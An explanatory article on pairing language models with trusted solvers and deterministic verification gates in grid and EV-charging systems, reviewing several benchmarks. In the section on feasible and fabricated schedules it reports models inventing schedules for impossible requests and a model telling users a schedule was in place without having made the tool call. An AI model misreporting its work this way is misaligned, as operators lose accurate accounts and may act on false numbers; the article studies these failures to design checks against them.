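# Using language models as interfaces to verified tools in safety-critical numerical systems

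## Language model, trusted tool and verification gate

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can hold a conversation, follow instructions and write computer code. Engineers have begun to use them as front ends to older numerical software in settings where a wrong number can cause harm, such as power grids, railways and hospitals. In one design, the model talks to the user and chooses which program to run, that program does every calculation, and separate fixed code tests the result before anyone sees or acts on it. Most systems of this kind are research prototypes that their builders have tested on benchmark cases rather than in control rooms or hospital wards.

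The power engineering paper *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a language model, a trusted tool and a verification gate. The language model interprets the request, plans the task and explains the result. The trusted tool computes the numbers. It is a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations or constraints), a simulator or a calculator, and it has explicit assumptions and output that others can check. The verification gate is ordinary deterministic code that tests the output against stated conditions and blocks whatever fails.

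### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a grid operator types, "Can the grid survive the loss of line 12?" When a transmission line drops out, its power shifts at once onto the remaining lines, and if one of those overloads and trips too, the failure can spread. Grid planners therefore use a test called N−1 screening to check that the system would stay within its limits after the loss of any single component.

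The model first translates the operator's words into the formal input a tool needs. It fetches the current network layout and pattern of generation and demand, and marks line 12 as out of service. A serious error can enter at this step, before any calculation. If the model marks line 21 instead, and line 21 exists, the later steps will produce correct results for an outage the operator didn't ask about.

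Next the model calls a power-flow solver. The solver solves for the voltages at which the power entering each junction of the network equals the power leaving it, then uses those voltages to calculate the load on each line. The model supplies only the input to this step.

The gate then checks the solver's status report to see whether the calculation settled on a solution. It also computes residuals, the amounts by which the result misses each condition, and compares them with allowed tolerances. For this request, the gate should withhold the answer if the power balance does not add up, but an overloaded line should not by itself block the answer, because the operator needs to know about it. If the operator then asks for a remedy, the model can call a second solver to search for one. In that case, an overload that remains after the proposed remedy is a reason to reject it.

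In the final step, the model reports the tool's output in words. The gate also tests the report's faithfulness, meaning its agreement with what the tool returned. Rojas and colleagues suggest tolerances of one thousandth of the nominal voltage for voltages and 1% for line flows. Their measure checks each number in the report against the tool's output. A report that omits the one overloaded line would score perfectly, so a gate for this request also needs to test completeness.

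When a check fails, the system may correct its setup and try again a limited number of times. If every attempt fails, it should state that it has no verified answer and explain why, which is called safe failure. A system is solver-grounded if it reports a number only when a trusted tool produced it and the gate passed it. The operator still decides what to do about line 12.

### Why a wrong number reads like a right one

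A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to its training text. This objective does not include the physics of a circuit. After the words "total reactive power:", the model produces a number with the right units and a sensible number of digits, whether or not it has calculated the value. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, but this does not guarantee correct arithmetic either.

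Rojas and colleagues give a textbook example in which three electrical loads run in parallel: 200 watts at unity power factor, 400 watts at 0.8 lagging and 300 watts at 0.9 leading. The task is to find the totals, including reactive power, which moves back and forth between source and load without doing work. The second load contributes 300 units of reactive power and the third subtracts about 145.3, so the total is 154.7. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the other three totals correctly but put the reactive power at 100. This contradicts its own totals for apparent power (913.2) and active power (900), since the square root of 913.2² − 900² is 154.7, but a reader would have to redo the calculation to notice. When the prompt included two solved examples, the model's answer was 154.7.

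GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics. However, a lower error rate does not help readers spot the remaining errors, because they have the same format and confident tone as the rest of the output.

### Tool calls

A tool call gets the number from a function outside the model. The model writes a short block of structured text that names the function and its inputs, for instance "run power flow" with "line 12 out". The software around the model recognises the block, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model can then make another call or write its answer. *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) describes this cycle of reasoning, action and observation. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer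 who wraps a solver once according to this standard can connect it to any compatible model.

In Szeider's own system, the model describes a scheduling or logic problem one line at a time, and the server validates each line before accepting it. In one example, the model submits a garbled variable declaration, the server returns "unexpected integer", and the model sends a corrected line. This validation catches malformed input but not well-formed constraints that differ from what the user intended, so Szeider adds a second language model to review the solution against the original problem. That reviewer may be useful, but it is not a verification gate in the sense used here, because its verdict is also generated text.

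Tools also differ in whether they can change anything outside the conversation. A read tool only retrieves or computes something, such as a weather forecast, a market price or a power flow on a copy of the network. A write tool can send a control command, update a schedule or submit a bid to a market. The question about line 12 needs only read tools. Rojas and colleagues want a write tool's actions to pass simulation, rule checks or human approval before they take effect. Read tools can also cause harm, since an operator who trusts a misreported voltage may give the wrong order.

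### What the design is not

The simplest alternative is a model that answers from memory, without tools. Researchers use it as a model-only baseline, in which the model must produce the numbers itself. Giving the model the relevant manuals helps it answer questions about rules and procedures, but does not give it a way to compute a power flow.

A model that writes and runs its own code is closer to the systems described here. In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues proposed program-aided language models, in which the model writes a short Python program to solve a word problem and the Python interpreter does the arithmetic. This prevents arithmetic errors, and the systems described here developed directly from it. But the model writes a new method of calculation each time, and if it uses the wrong formula, the interpreter will evaluate that formula without detecting the error. A trusted power-flow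 solver has a fixed method and known assumptions, and engineers have years of experience of where it fails. The distinction is not sharp, because a model that writes a long input file for a general-purpose solver is doing something close to programming. The more of the problem the model has to write, the more there is to check.

Learned controllers are neural networks that turn measurements directly into commands. No solver stands between the network and the equipment, so there may be no separate calculation to inspect. Rojas and colleagues cite work that trains a language model to replace the kind of controller that normally solves an optimisation problem at every time step. A gate can check a learned controller's commands too, but it has to do so without a solver's working to refer to. Control engineers faced this problem long before language models.

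### Older engineering ideas

The idea of a small checker that everything must pass through comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. His answer was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do, such as read or write. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time failed all three requirements. Testers had broken into it several times, it suspended memory checks while running most of its own code, and it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) derives the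 reference monitor from the work of Lampson and of Graham and Denning.

All three requirements also apply to a verification gate. An assistant that may answer "easy" questions without the tool violates the second. Unlike a reference monitor, which checks only whether an action is permitted, a gate on a numerical system must also check whether a result is correct.

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois published the Simplex architecture in 2001. It switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, and his doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) writes that the combined system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. A fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify is allowed to rearrange the items in a list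 but not to add, delete or alter any. A simple test then checks whether the list is in order. If the test fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, a slow, verified program sorts the list. For a controller, there is often no test of whether a command is correct, so Simplex makes the easier check of whether the system would still be within its stability margin after executing it. If not, Simplex rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the command without proof that it is correct. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a simpler backup, based on the control laws of the 747, can handle.

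Sha counts people, such as a patient pressing the button of a morphine pump, among the components that no one can verify. A language model is another such component. The fallback differs, because an assistant that answers questions can fail safely by declining to answer, whereas an aircraft needs a controller at every moment.

The remaining idea comes from *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), which describes programs that return, with each output, a certificate that a simple independent checker can confirm. In the paper's introductory example, a program determines whether the points of a network can be given two colours so that every link joins different colours. If they can, the program returns a colouring, and the checker goes through the links. If they can't, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate.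 The user doesn't need to trust the program or know how it found the loop, but should be able to see why the loop proves that no such colouring exists. Checking one output this way avoids the much harder task of proving the whole program correct.

Anyone can partly check a power-flow solution by putting its voltages back into the balance equations and measuring the mismatch. But a solver's failure to find a solution does not prove that none exists. In that case, a careful report on line 12 would give the result as "no verified answer", not as a grid collapse.

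### Why AI safety researchers take an interest

A large language model has too many internal parts for anyone to read through and certify, so the design described here lets people scrutinize a few steps outside the model instead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the general case for this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper without experiments whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They start by arguing that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Test results also assume that later use will resemble the test, which is doubtful for a system that changes its own surroundings.

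Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model. No output takes effect without the verifier's approval, however the AI arrived at it. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people need to understand only that program, not the AI or even the proof.

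The grid assistant resembles this scheme on a smaller scale. Its world model is the network model inside the solver, its specification is a list of voltage and line limits, and its verifier is the gate. Power engineers had network models and limits long before language models existed, which makes the grid a favourable case. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become much harder to write as systems become more general, and ask how one would formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice.

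Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that every such guarantee is relative to the world model. In their simple illustration, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They would also monitor the system for signs that the model no longer fits, and keep a trustworthy backup ready to bring the system to a safe state, much as in Simplex.

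The reply is a good one, but people must still judge whether the network model matches the real grid and whether the limits are right, which takes more than understanding the checking program. The grid assistant also has a gap that the full scheme is meant to close. Its gate checks numbers but not the sentences the language model writes around them. An operator may act on a sentence such as "The overload on line 7 is minor and should clear by itself," which may contain no figure to compare with the solver's output.

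## Scheduling electric-car charging with and without a solver

Car parks often install more chargers than their electrical supply can run at once. *Adaptive Charging Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a Caltech garage where a transformer rated at 150 kVA (roughly 150 kW) feeds 54 chargers that could together draw 2.4 times that amount. Software therefore has to set how much power each car gets and when. The task suits a verification gate because a few lines of code can add up the power in a schedule and compare it with the limits. Rojas and colleagues ran this task with and without a solver in one of four case studies. The other three covered power flow, grid repair and wind forecasting.

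### The optimisation problem

The day has 96 steps of a quarter of an hour. The solver chooses pᵢₜ, the power in kilowatts that car i receives in step t, so as to minimise

Δt × Σₜ πₜ Σᵢ pᵢₜ + λ × Σᵢ uᵢ

Here Δt is the length of a step in hours, πₜ is the electricity price, and uᵢ is the energy that car i asked for but will not receive. The first term is the electricity bill and the second is a penalty, at a rate of λ dollars per kilowatt-hour, for unmet energy. The schedule must also meet four conditions:

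- **Charging window:** pᵢₜ = 0 before the car arrives and after it leaves.
- **Charger limit:** 0 ≤ pᵢₜ ≤ mᵢ, where mᵢ is the most power that car i can take.
- **Site cap:** Σᵢ pᵢₜ ≤ 50 kW in every step.
- **Energy balance:** Δt × Σₜ pᵢₜ + uᵢ = Eᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0, where Eᵢ is the energy the driver requested.

Engineers call uᵢ a slack variable. Without it, the solver could not return a schedule for anyone if the site could not meet even one request in full. Rojas and colleagues set λ at one million dollars per kilowatt-hour, while electricity costs at most 45 cents, so the solver never leaves a car short to save money. Because the objective and conditions are all linear, standard software can find a provably optimal schedule. Rojas and colleagues use CVXPY, an open-source Python package.

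Suppose two cars share a site for two hours. Each can take at most 7 kW, the site cap is 10 kW, car A needs 12 kWh and car B needs 9 kWh. One optimal schedule gives A 6 kW and B 4 kW throughout, so A receives its full 12 kWh and B receives 8, which is 1 kWh too little. No schedule can reduce the total shortfall, because the site can deliver at most 10 × 2 = 20 kWh and the cars need 21. Giving A 5.5 kW and B 4.5 kW costs the same and also leaves 1 kWh unmet, but the shortfall is then A's, so the objective does not determine which driver receives less than they need.

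A language model without a solver might propose 6 kW for A and 4.5 kW for B. The gate rejects this proposal because the total is 10.5 kW, which gives a residual of 0.5 kW on the site cap. The proposal still looks better than the optimum, since both cars would leave with all the energy they asked for and neither exceeds its 7 kW limit.

### The rule in symbols

Let x be the user's request, c any other context such as instructions or retrieved documents, z the collected outputs of the tools, and y the response that the model drafts from all of these. The gate that Rojas and colleagues define is a function

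V(x, c, z, y) = (pass or fail; ρ₁, …, ρₘ)

in which each ρ is the residual of one condition. The status is "pass" only if every residual lies within its tolerance, and a system is solver-grounded only if its final response passes.

Constraint checks test whether the result respects physical and operational limits, such as the site cap. Faithfulness checks compare each number in y with the matching number in z. An answer can pass one kind of check and fail the other. If the solver returns 6 and 4 kW and the model writes that B will receive 9 kWh, the schedule is sound but the report is wrong by 1 kWh. If the model passes the solver a site cap of 10.5 kW by mistake, the solver can return 6 and 4.5 kW. An accurate report of that schedule passes the faithfulness checks but fails the constraint check if the gate has its own record of the true cap.

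Unmet energy is hard to classify in this scheme. Rojas and colleagues list total energy shortfall among the constraint checks. With a tolerance of zero, the best possible schedule for A and B would fail by 1 kWh, and a system that followed the rule strictly would withhold it. In their experiment, the checker flags the solver's own optimal schedules on congested days, but they still count those schedules as correct. It seems more sensible to block only schedules that break a window, charger limit or site cap, and to report any shortfall to the user. The examples below therefore call a schedule "feasible" if it meets those three limits, even if it leaves a shortfall.

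Four measures follow from the rule. The feasibility rate is the share of runs whose tool-derived solution passes all the constraint checks. If a system answers the two-car request ten times, nine times with 6 and 4 kW and once with 6 and 4.5 kW, its feasibility rate is 0.9. Reliability over k trials, written passᵏ, is a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which all k trials are feasible. With k = 10, the two-car scenario scores zero. A system that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each trial, succeeds on five trials in a row only 59% of the time.

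Faithfulness is the share of reported numbers that lie within tolerance of the tool's values. A report of 12 kWh for A, 9 kWh for B, a peak of 10 kW and 1 kWh unmet scores 0.75, because the tool's value for B is 8 kWh. The safe-failure rate is the share of runs failing verification that end in a safe failure. For the schedule of 6 and 4.5 kW, a safe failure would be a message such as "No verified schedule: the site cap is exceeded by 0.5 kW." If the model trimmed B to 4 kW and presented the result as the solver's, that would count as an unsafe failure, even though 4 kW is correct.

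### How EVAgent works

EVAgent, the charging assistant that Rojas and colleagues built, works in three stages. The model first extracts each car's arrival, departure, energy and maximum power from the user's text, and requests any missing details from the user. It then passes these parameters to the CVXPY tool, which returns the full schedule and a summary of cost, peak load, unmet energy and the percentage of cars fully served. Finally, a checker tests the result, and the model explains it using the tool's numbers.

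In one published run, a user describes seven cars in a single sentence. The first arrives at 6 pm, leaves at 10 pm and needs 20 kWh, and the model has to convert those times to steps 72 and 88 of the day. The solver finds a schedule that delivers all the energy the seven cars need, with a peak of 17.38 kW. The user can then ask what would happen if a charger broke, the site cap changed or more cars arrived, because the tool has a parameter for each.

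*Large Foundation Models for Power Systems* (2023) already used this basic arrangement. Its instructions describe a ready-made charging solver and direct the model to ask the user for the necessary parameters. In both systems, the model only fills in the inputs to equations that an engineer has already written.

### Twenty days of charging data

The experiment used 20 days of recorded charging sessions from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory site in Caltech's public dataset. Electricity cost 45 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 9 pm and 12 cents otherwise. Rojas and colleagues compared the solver alone, EVAgent, and a model-only baseline that wrote the schedule itself. They tested EVAgent and the baseline with both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with five runs each. The same checker scored every schedule. The figures below are averages.

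| Method | Cost ($) | Peak load (kW) | Unmet energy (kWh) | Fully served | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 100.83 | 47.35 | 27.82 | 71.31% | 15.80 |
| EVAgent with either model | 100.83 | 47.35 | 27.82 | 71.31% | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.29 | 76.90 | 209.47 | 36.36% | 121.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 62.84 | 28.07 | 264.61 | 27.93% | 97.54 |

Both baselines cost less than the optimum only because they left some charging demand unmet. Sonnet left 237 kWh more unmet than the solver and spent $37.99 less, or 16 cents less for each extra kilowatt-hour it failed to deliver. GPT-4o's schedules were poor even allowing for the missing energy. It left 182 kWh more unmet than the solver, which should have saved at least $21.80 at the cheapest rate, but its bill was only $5.54 lower. It must have bought more energy at the peak price or given some cars more than requested.

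Rojas and colleagues write that both baselines exceed the 50 kW site cap. GPT-4o's mean peak of 76.90 kW supports this, but Sonnet's was only 28.07 kW. Sonnet may have exceeded the cap on particular days, which an average would hide. The solver left about 29% of sessions short, and all of its 15.80 flags were for shortfalls. At the same ratio, the 72% of sessions that Sonnet left short would account for about 40 of its 97.54 flags. This suggests that more than 50 were for charging outside the permitted window, exceeding a charger's limit or exceeding the site cap. The estimate is rough because busy days weigh differently in the two averages.

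EVAgent's perfect match is little evidence of either model's skill at scheduling, because CVXPY did the scheduling. Rojas and colleagues themselves call the match "the expected outcome rather than a finding". They tested whether each model read the sessions correctly, called the tool and passed on the results without introducing an error. Each model succeeded in all 100 attempts, but even if the attempts were independent, a true error rate of up to about 3% could produce such a record. The researchers could also detect misread sessions by running the solver on the original structured data, whereas a deployed assistant would often have only the user's sentence.

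EVAgent took about 30 seconds per day of data, compared with less than a second for the solver alone. Rojas and colleagues argue that the extra time is justified because EVAgent can handle loosely worded requests and follow-up questions. That may be true for a site manager exploring options, but for ordinary drivers a form can do the same job. In the Caltech network that Lee and colleagues describe, drivers use an app to scan a code on the charger and enter their departure time and the energy they need.

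The baseline is also weak, because it had to write out up to 96 numbers per car without running any code. Still, models newer than GPT-4o have also struggled to produce solutions directly. *ConstraintBench* (2026) tested six frontier models on 200 optimisation tasks from ten fields. The best model satisfied all the constraints in 65.0% of tasks, and no model gave an answer that was both feasible and optimal in more than 30.5%.

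### Feasible schedules and fabricated ones

A gate that checks only limits will accept a bad schedule that stays within them. If car A receives 5 kW and car B receives 3 kW, the schedule meets every hard limit but leaves the cars 5 kWh short instead of 1 kWh. EVAgent avoids this because an optimiser produces its schedule. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, tested the alternative, in which the language model proposes the schedule and deterministic code accepts or rejects it. The task was to plan a day's electricity use for a simulated home with a washing machine, a dishwasher, an electric car and a heat pump.

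In the first trials, the checker reported only the first violation it found, and no whole-home schedule passed. When the checker returned a fuller set of corrections, two versions of the open model Qwen 3.5 produced acceptable schedules in all six runs. But each version produced the same schedule in all three of its runs, so the result rests on two schedules. One cost 18.56% more than the solver's optimum and the other 87.77% more. The solver found the optimum in about 0.05 seconds, while the models took 34 and 85 seconds on average.

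A gate can do better if it also checks for optimality. A and B request 21 kWh and only 20 kWh is available, which proves that every schedule leaves at least 1 kWh unmet. For larger problems, linear-program solvers can return multipliers, called dual values, that provide a similar proof.

EVAgent never returned a schedule that broke a hard limit, so the experiment doesn't show how it behaves when it has no valid answer. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested this with home appliances and an electric car. Their models had tools to look up prices and find cheap periods, but chose and committed the start times themselves. This worked well on ordinary days, when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the optimum in every run that scheduled all three appliances. The researchers then added requests that no schedule could satisfy. Qwen-3 invented a schedule in seven runs and Llama-3.3 in six,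 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported every such request as impossible.

GPT-4o-mini exceeded the 9 kW household power cap in every test that included it. Its schedules that violated constraints appeared to cost 152.9% less than the optimum on average, but as with the charging baselines, the saving came from ignoring the constraints. The saving can exceed 100% because electricity prices on the tariff sometimes fall below zero.

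Some failures did not show in the model's explanation. Claude and Gemini both correctly stated a 6:30 am deadline but then committed a start time half an hour too late. When Claude had to write its actions as ordinary text instead of structured function calls, it failed in half of all runs. In 89% of its failed single-appliance runs, it made no tool call but told the user that the schedule was in place. Jonah and colleagues conclude that independent code should check every committed schedule before any device acts on it.

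### The charging site outside the model

The solver's answer is optimal only for the site as the equations describe it. Lee and colleagues, who ran a real charging network at Caltech from 2016, found that several common assumptions did not hold in practice. Their system, which uses optimisation without a language model, was operating at more than 100 other sites by 2020.

One simplification is that the site has a single cap on total power. The garage has a three-phase supply, and each charger connects between two of the phases. If too many cars charge on the same pair, the current in one part of the system can exceed its limit even when total power is within the cap. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the current at each transformer and breaker, taking its phase into account. A gate that checks only the 50 kW total would miss this overload.

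Chargers also cannot deliver every power level. One common type at Caltech accepts only 0, 8, 16, 24 or 32 amps, so at the garage's 208 volts car A could have about 5.0 or 6.7 kW but not 6. These settings are upper limits, and a car may draw less as its battery fills. The Caltech system measures what each car draws and calculates a new schedule whenever a car arrives or leaves, a driver changes a request, or a set time, such as five minutes, passes. In the 20-day benchmark, the solver instead receives all of each day's arrivals and departures in advance.

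Drivers' estimates are another source of error. Lee and colleagues describe the information entered in their app as often highly inaccurate. A language model may make it easier for drivers to give an estimate, but the estimate will still be wrong if the driver leaves an hour early.

### When the model writes the problem

EVAgent can answer only the kinds of question its equations cover. Letting the language model write the optimisation problem too is more flexible. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) does this for unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power stations to switch on in each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost. Unit commitment is harder than scheduling car charging because stations are either on or off, take time to start, and must often stay on or off for a minimum period.

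In their system, GPT-4 first extracts the generators, costs, limits and demand from the user's description. Code checks the types, ranges and completeness of this data. The model then fills in a standard template for the problem and writes a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver. If the program fails or the resulting schedule violates the user's specification, the system describes the fault to the model, which can try again up to five times.

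Hu and colleagues report 100% success on their own test scenarios. They measure quality mainly by the solver's optimality gap, which is the distance between the best schedule it has found and the best that could still exist. This gap applies to the problem as the language model wrote it, so if the model had entered a fuel cost wrongly, the solver could close the gap to zero and return the best schedule for the wrong costs. Hu and colleagues also check each schedule against the original constraints, which would expose a missing limit if a schedule broke it.

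The two-car example shows why that separate check matters. If the model leaves the site cap out of the charging problem, the solver will return 6 kW for A and 4.5 kW for B, satisfy every condition it received, and report success. A gate that takes its conditions from the model's version of the problem will accept the result.

Giving the model less to write can help. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) compares three ways of using Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on scheduling problems. The model produced feasible schedules in 23.7% of cases when it wrote them directly, 21.7% when it wrote general solver code, and 55.3% when it described the problem in a purpose-built formal language. At least half of the feasible schedules produced with the formal language matched the best known.

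Another approach is to change the numbers in the written problem and check whether its solution changes as it should. Li and Hai (2026) derive such tests from optimisation theory in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. For example, raising a capacity should never make the best result worse. A similar test for A and B would set the site cap to zero. A correct version of the problem would then deliver no power, while a version without the cap would still return 6 and 4.5 kW. Li and Hai evaluated their tests by planting errors in correct models. The tests raised no false alarms and caught 56.1% of the core errors, so a problem that passes them all may still be the wrong one.

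## What goes wrong when the model calculates power flows itself

Checking a charging schedule takes little more than addition. Calculating power flow is harder, because electricity divides among the lines of a network according to physical laws, and the load on each line depends on conditions throughout the network. Rojas and colleagues built a second assistant, PFAgent, which uses a solver to answer questions about power flow, and compared it with a baseline in which the language model works without one.

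### The power-flow equations

Engineers call each junction of a network a bus. In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at bus i has a magnitude Vᵢ and an angle θᵢ, which measures how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus. Magnitudes are usually in "per unit", where 1.0 is the nominal voltage. If Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the net active and reactive power that generators and loads feed into bus i, then

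Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − Bᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The sums run over all buses, and the constants G and B come from the resistance and reactance of the lines. At a load bus, the engineer knows P and Q and needs the voltage and angle. At a generator bus, the engineer knows P and V. One reference bus has a fixed voltage and angle, and its generator supplies the power lost in the lines. The unknowns multiply one another and appear inside sines and cosines, so for a network of ordinary size no formula gives them directly, and a solver has to start from a guess and improve it.

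Take a single line that feeds one load. The sending end is at 1.0 per unit, the line has a reactance of 0.1 and no resistance, and the load draws 0.9 units of reactive power and no active power. The equations then reduce to V(1 − V) = 0.09, where V is the voltage at the load. The Newton-Raphson method measures the mismatch at the current guess and uses the slope of the equation there to choose the next one. Starting from 1, it gives 0.91, then 0.9001, then 0.9000. In a real network the slope becomes a matrix J of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, and each step solves a set of linear equations:

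xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − J(xₖ)⁻¹ F(xₖ)

Here x holds all the unknown voltages and angles, and F(x) holds the mismatches.

Even the small example has a second solution, V = 0.1, which Newton-Raphson will find if it starts from 0. That is a tenth of the nominal voltage, too low for running a grid. Because V(1 − V) cannot exceed 0.25, the equation has no solution for a load of more than 2.5 units.

A correct solution may still describe an unacceptable grid. Operators typically keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, so the load's voltage of 0.9 is too low. Each line also has a thermal limit, a cap on the apparent power it may carry, because current heats the conductor.

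### PFAgent with and without its solver

PFAgent works much like EVAgent, but its tool is pandapower, an open-source package that solves the power-flow equations by Newton-Raphson. In one published run, a user asks for the voltage violations in a 14-bus network. The solver converges in four iterations, and the model correctly lists three buses above 1.05. The user can then disconnect a line or change a load and ask again.

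The experiment used four standard IEEE test networks with 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. The published solutions are probably in the models' training data, so Rojas and colleagues randomly altered the loads and generator settings to make 40 versions of each network. Three models attempted every version with and without the solver. The table gives the mean error in the active power on each line, in megawatts.

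| Method | 14 buses | 30 buses | 57 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 5.23 | 10.93 | 31.10 | 67.83 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 2.29 | 7.29 | 31.84 | 53.66 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 3.13 | 6.43 | 40.64 | 98.79 |
| PFAgent with any of the three | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0016–0.0025 |

Voltages are easier to get nearly right than line flows, because in a healthy grid they all lie near 1.0 per unit, so a guess near 1.0 is never far wrong. On the 118-bus network, all three models came within 0.009 per unit on average. Line flows depend on small differences between voltage angles. With a typical base of 100 MVA, an error of one degree across a line with a reactance of 0.05 per unit shifts the flow by about 35 MW. This probably explains why GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on voltages in all four networks but did worse on line flows in three of them. For no obvious reason, even the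 voltages were poor on the 57-bus network, where the mean error was between 0.087 and 0.100 per unit, nearly the width of the whole permitted band.

As with EVAgent, the close match shows only that the models passed on the solver's numbers intact. The average error of 0.0025 MW is what rounding to two decimal places would produce.

Engineers can separately test whether pandapower itself is right. *An Open Synthetic Test System for the Jordanian Transmission Grid* (2026) compares pandapower with MATPOWER, another established package, on the same grid and reports a largest voltage difference of 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) uses an independent program to put each solver's output back into the balance equations. Some solvers failed this kind of scrutiny, with problems that included poor scaling beyond small grids and runs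 on graphics processors that returned "not a number", which the paper links to a beta version of a software library.

### Smaller networks and single equations

Calculating power flows in text is difficult for a model even when the network has three buses rather than 118. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested models on Gauss-Seidel, an older method that updates one bus at a time and needs no Jacobian. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 54% of its answers within 5% of the correct value, but only 10% were within the 1% that the researchers call solver-grade. When Gemini received the same kind of problem as structured data and had to show its iterations, the share within 5% fell to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 38% regardless of the format.

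Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on 100 new cases with related prompts. The models ranked in the same order, but Gemini now did best with a format that had been among its worst, which asked for an explicit trace of the iterations. An engineer who had chosen Gemini's prompt from the earlier results would not have had the best one for the new cases.

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026), the most recent test of models without tools or code, put 200 harder questions about power systems to ten models. GPT-5.4 scored highest, correctly answering 60% of the numerical questions and 62.5% of those that asked which operating limits a network violated. Its median time on the questions about limits was 193 seconds. At that rate, screening 100 possible outages one after another would take more than five hours.

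Other branches of engineering also have equations that need iteration, often with just one unknown. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, tested six models on 100 such problems from seven fields. One concerns a satellite's position on an elliptical orbit, which depends on an angle E through Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E. No rearrangement isolates E, so it has to be found by iteration. If M and e are both 0.6, E is about 1.147 radians. Each model answered every problem in two ways. In the direct condition, it gave the number itself. In the assisted condition, it wrote the equation and a starting guess, and a Newton-Raphson program solved the equation.

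Across the six models, the mean relative error was 100% for direct answers and 25.7% with the solver. Most of that reduction came from 16 problems on electronic circuits containing a diode, where current rises exponentially with voltage. The error on those problems fell from 509.8% to 35.3%. Without them, the averages would be about 28% and 24%. The solver made no difference in thermodynamics and hardly helped in pipe flow, where the models were already within 8%, perhaps because engineering texts are full of tables and approximations for the pipe-flow equation.

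The study's design also favours the solver. To determine when to stop, its program compared each guess with the known correct answer, which an engineer with a real problem would not have. Kodathala and Vunnam also rounded the correct answers to three decimal places, although some were around 0.001. A direct answer of 0.0014 could therefore count as 40% off even if it was right.

An average error of 24% to 26% is far too high for Newton-Raphson on a correct equation. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the remaining spikes to models setting up the wrong equation, which is a translation error. Skill at translation also seems to differ from skill at calculation, since Gemini 2.5 Lite was the worst of the six models at direct answers and the best with the solver.

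### The case for barring the model from calculating

Rojas and colleagues propose that the model should never compute physical quantities, however good it is. The argument is that models make numerical errors that look like correct answers, supply no evidence that anyone can check, and can give different answers to the same question on different runs. The obvious objection is that models improve quickly.

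That reply is strongest against the premise about errors. In the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, GPT-5.1 identified limit violations correctly in 32.5% of questions, and the later GPT-5.4 did so in 62.5%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better still. Progress isn't uniform, as GPT-5.5's line flows show, but a rule for safety-critical systems shouldn't depend on models staying bad at arithmetic.

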